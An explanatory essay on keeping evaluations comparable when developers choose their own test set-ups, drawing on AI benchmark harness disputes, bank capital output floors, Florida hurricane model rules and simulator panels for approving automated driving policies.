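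OpenAI had already argued for its own settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With two settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI recommended these settings for comparisons because they match how people use its products. ARC Prize replied that standardised settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

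Each side has a point because they are comparing different policies. Software that controls what a model remembers affects which action it chooses, so here it counts as part of the policy. Astra with notes and Astra with preserved reasoning are therefore two policies, and someone who will use only the second has little interest in the first one's score. A comparison between companies needs an agreed boundary between the policy and the test. Otherwise, a developer can improve its result by moving that boundary.

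The choice of harness can even change which company comes first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports standard-harness scores of 81.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* puts OpenAI ahead, listing 97.72 per cent for Claude and 100 for GPT. If Faisal's figures are right, the listed scores must come from the companies' own set-ups. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained more than either, going from 49.8 to 97.5 per cent. Because the change of harness moved the models' scores by different amounts, its effect does not cancel out when the models are compared, as a simulator's average error would. All three listed scores are also close to 100, which leaves little room for differences to show.

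### Banks that measure their own risk

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for longer. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. Supervisors allow some banks to calculate the weights with their own models, and a bank whose model shows less risk can hold less capital. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, reported that differences in banks' practices could move some banks' capital ratios up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10 per cent benchmark.

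The committee's reforms of 2017 kept the internal models but limited how much a bank can gain from them. Under the output floor,

assets counted = max(own models' result, 0.725 × standard method's result).

Suppose the standard method gives 100 billion euros for each of two similar banks, while their own models give 60 and 80 billion. Under the full floor of 72.5 per cent, the first bank has to count 72.5 billion, and the gap between the banks shrinks from 20 billion to 7.5 billion. Under the timetable the EU enacted in 2024, the floor is 55 per cent in 2026 and reaches 72.5 per cent in 2030.

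An approver could apply the same idea to simulators. Suppose a developer's own panel predicts 2 accidents per million kilometres, and a reference simulator predicts 6. If the floor is 72.5 per cent of the reference prediction, the approver treats the policy's accident rate as at least 4.35, which exceeds a limit of 4. The developer gains less from finding a lenient panel, but the approver may reject a policy that is much safer than the reference simulator predicts. The floor also depends on the quality of the reference simulator, and is zero if that simulator misses a danger altogether.

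### Florida's hurricane models

Florida regulates the hurricane simulators that home insurers use to justify their premiums. Several companies sell these computer models. Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 627.062* requires an insurer to estimate projected hurricane losses with a model or method that a state commission of experts has found acceptable or reliable. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) leaves the final decision about rates to the insurance regulators, which separates the review of a model from the review of how an insurer uses it.

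Acceptance applies to a particular version of a model and expires. In an August 2025 letter, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2026) confirmed that one build of a Moody's hurricane model worked equivalently on a newer software platform, and set the acceptance to expire in November 2027. The commission must also revise its standards or methods every odd-numbered year, according to its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). When it accepts a new version of a model, insurers can file with the old one for up to three more months, under Justia's *Florida Administrative Code* as of November 2024.

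Those rules also require an insurer that averages several accepted models to declare that it uses the same average statewide, and to give an actuarial justification for any weights. The first requirement prevents an insurer from raising its total by changing the weights between regions. Suppose one model predicts yearly losses of $100 per house in the north and $140 in the south, and another predicts the reverse. Both models, and any average with fixed weights, give a total of $240 for one house in each region. An insurer that could change the weights by region would use the higher figure in both and reach $280, more than either model predicts. A driving developer could similarly understate risk by using one simulator for cities and another for motorways, choosing the more lenient one each time.

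The Florida rules make a single insurer's filing consistent, but two insurers can still use different accepted models. The state's public hurricane model partly addresses this. The law, as published by FindLaw, lets the regulator use this model to review filings and allows home insurers access to it, including its assumptions and detailed results. The regulator can therefore compare every filing with the same reference while insurers keep their own models.

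### Simulation in driving approvals

Rules on automated driving have focused on whether each manufacturer's simulation is good enough for its purpose. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, lets a manufacturer use simulated tests as evidence if it shows that its tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can represent, how accurate they are, whether their code and data are correct, whether people can use them properly and whether they suit the test. The manufacturer must validate the tools against physical tests. UN guidelines on validating automated driving systems set out a similar assessment, and the UN's vehicle-regulation forum has since worked on binding international rules.

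A credibility assessment can exclude a very inaccurate simulator, but it does not make two manufacturers use the same one. Both may use simulators that match physical tests to within 10 per cent, one erring towards leniency and the other towards strictness, and someone reading the two approvals would not know. Comparisons outside the approval process are no easier, since one practitioner told Song and colleagues that self-driving developers rarely share comparable results, sensor set-ups or test procedures.

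### One panel for everyone, or a shared core

The most direct remedy is to run every policy on one fixed panel of simulators. The average errors then cancel when policies are compared, and the approver has to pay for and validate only one set of simulators. But the approver loses diversity, because every policy's evaluation is exposed to the errors that those simulators share. A panel chosen for ordinary cars may also be unfair to a vehicle with unusual sensors. Once developers know the simulators, they will tune policies to them, with the results that Ariq and Ahmad observed.

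The approver will also eventually have to replace simulators in a fixed panel, which breaks the comparison with every earlier policy unless the approver reruns some of those policies. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year, partly because private tasks may leak when it sends them to companies' systems, and it accepts that scores on different versions are not interchangeable. When it checks a submission, it allows a different gap between public and private scores for each version, because the relative difficulty of the public and private tasks changes.

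The approver can preserve some diversity among simulators by running every policy in simulators A and B, and each developer's policy in one or more extra simulators that vary between developers. The approver then compares developers only on their scores in A and B. If failing any simulator means rejection, a developer whose policy faces more extras still has a higher risk of a false rejection. The approver can avoid this by investigating a failure in an extra simulator instead of rejecting the policy. More investigations cost money, but the extras also help the approver detect tuning. A policy that does much better in A and B than in the extras, when other policies do not, may have been trained against A and B.

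### Reference policies on every panel

Developers can keep different panels and still compare results if every panel also runs the same reference policy. Take a reference policy R with a real success rate of 50 per cent. Simulator A, which adds 15 points, gives it 65, and B, which subtracts 15, gives it 35. Now compare each developer's policy with R in its own simulator:

X in simulator B: 55 − 35 = 20 points better than R,

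Y in simulator A: 75 − 65 = 10 points better than R.

The comparison correctly puts X 10 points ahead of Y, although the two never ran in the same simulator. It doesn't require R's real success rate. If real trials have established that rate, the approver can also correct the simulated success rates of X and Y and apply a fixed criterion.

The method fails when a simulator's error on the reference policy differs from its error on the new one. In the earlier table, simulator C's score was 8 points too low for X and 8 points too high for Y. If X were the reference, the correction would raise Y's score from 68 to 76, although its real success rate is 60. Using several reference policies, some cautious and some aggressive, would show that C's error varies, but not which correction applies to a new policy that resembles none of them.

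Reference policies can also be used to measure how strict a panel is, but this takes many more policies with verdicts than with scores. Suppose the approver runs 50 acceptable policies on the panel of three and on the panel of five. The expected pass rates are 61 and 44 per cent. If the errors in the two rates are independent, the standard error of the difference is almost 10 points, so chance could hide much of the 17-point difference. With 200 policies, the standard error falls to about 5 points, but few fields have 200 policies that real trials have shown to be acceptable.

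Where scores are available, this remedy probably achieves the most for the effort, because it doesn't require agreement on which simulator to use. The main extra work is running a handful of reference policies in every simulator. Companies may be unwilling to supply their policies to rivals, so the approver would need older or openly published ones. The approver should also keep some of the reference policies secret from simulator makers, who could otherwise adjust their simulators to score those policies correctly without fixing errors on others.

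### Publishing every verdict

If developers publish each simulator's score, readers can compare two policies in the simulators both ran in and apply their own rule to the rest. ARC Prize now labels the results from its two harnesses, reports them separately, and publishes replays of ARC-AGI-3 runs. Labels are not always enough, since the mismatched figures in the Astra episode spread anyway. Readers are less likely to repeat that mistake if the published table leaves a cell empty where a policy did not run in a simulator, instead of filling it with a score from another simulator.

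Publication doesn't guard against simulator shopping unless it includes the simulators that the developer tried and dropped. In the example with ten simulators, three published passes look the same whether the developer ran three tests or ten. An approver could require developers to register each formal test before it starts, and could check the register against the simulator companies' records. The register would still miss tests run on private copies of a simulator.

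Publishing takes little effort, but developers may object that detailed reports of failures reveal weaknesses to competitors or to anyone who wants to cause an accident. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that common standards and benchmarks could make results more comparable without disclosing proprietary systems. A developer could, for example, publish scores by type of road and give the full recordings only to the approver. The approver's auditors would then most need the details, and outsiders would have to trust those auditors.

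### Panels assigned by the reviewer

Shopping becomes much harder if the reviewer chooses the simulators and runs the tests. The reviewer could draw three at random from a pool of ten after the developer submits the policy. This keeps the pool diverse, and a developer cannot tune to the panel without tuning to most of the pool. But a random draw is fair only on average. Suppose half of the pool is lenient and wrongly fails 5 per cent of acceptable policies, while the other half is strict and wrongly fails 25 per cent. An acceptable policy would pass three lenient simulators 86 per cent of the time, but three strict ones only 42 per cent. The reviewer can remove this luck from comparisons by drawing one panel for all the policies submitted in the same period.

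It is the most expensive remedy, because the reviewer needs licences, staff and a working connection between each policy and each simulator. Making that connection took considerable work even for the one system that Borg and colleagues moved. Running the tests also costs money. At retail prices, ARC Prize's published runs of Astra, in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, cost about $360,000 in total, and each run exceeded the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. A reviewer who relaxes a spending limit for one developer has to relax it for the others, or the comparison is uneven again.

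The developer, in turn, has to let the reviewer run a valuable policy. It can keep the policy on its own computers and exchange only observations and actions with the simulator, but then the developer can see the test. ARC Prize has the same difficulty when it sends private games to companies' systems, so it requires the companies to agree not to retain the data. Its staff and board members must also stay out of decisions about any company in which they have an interest, and donors get no special access. A reviewer who assigns panels would need similar rules, because getting a lenient panel instead of a strict one can be worth a great deal to the developer.
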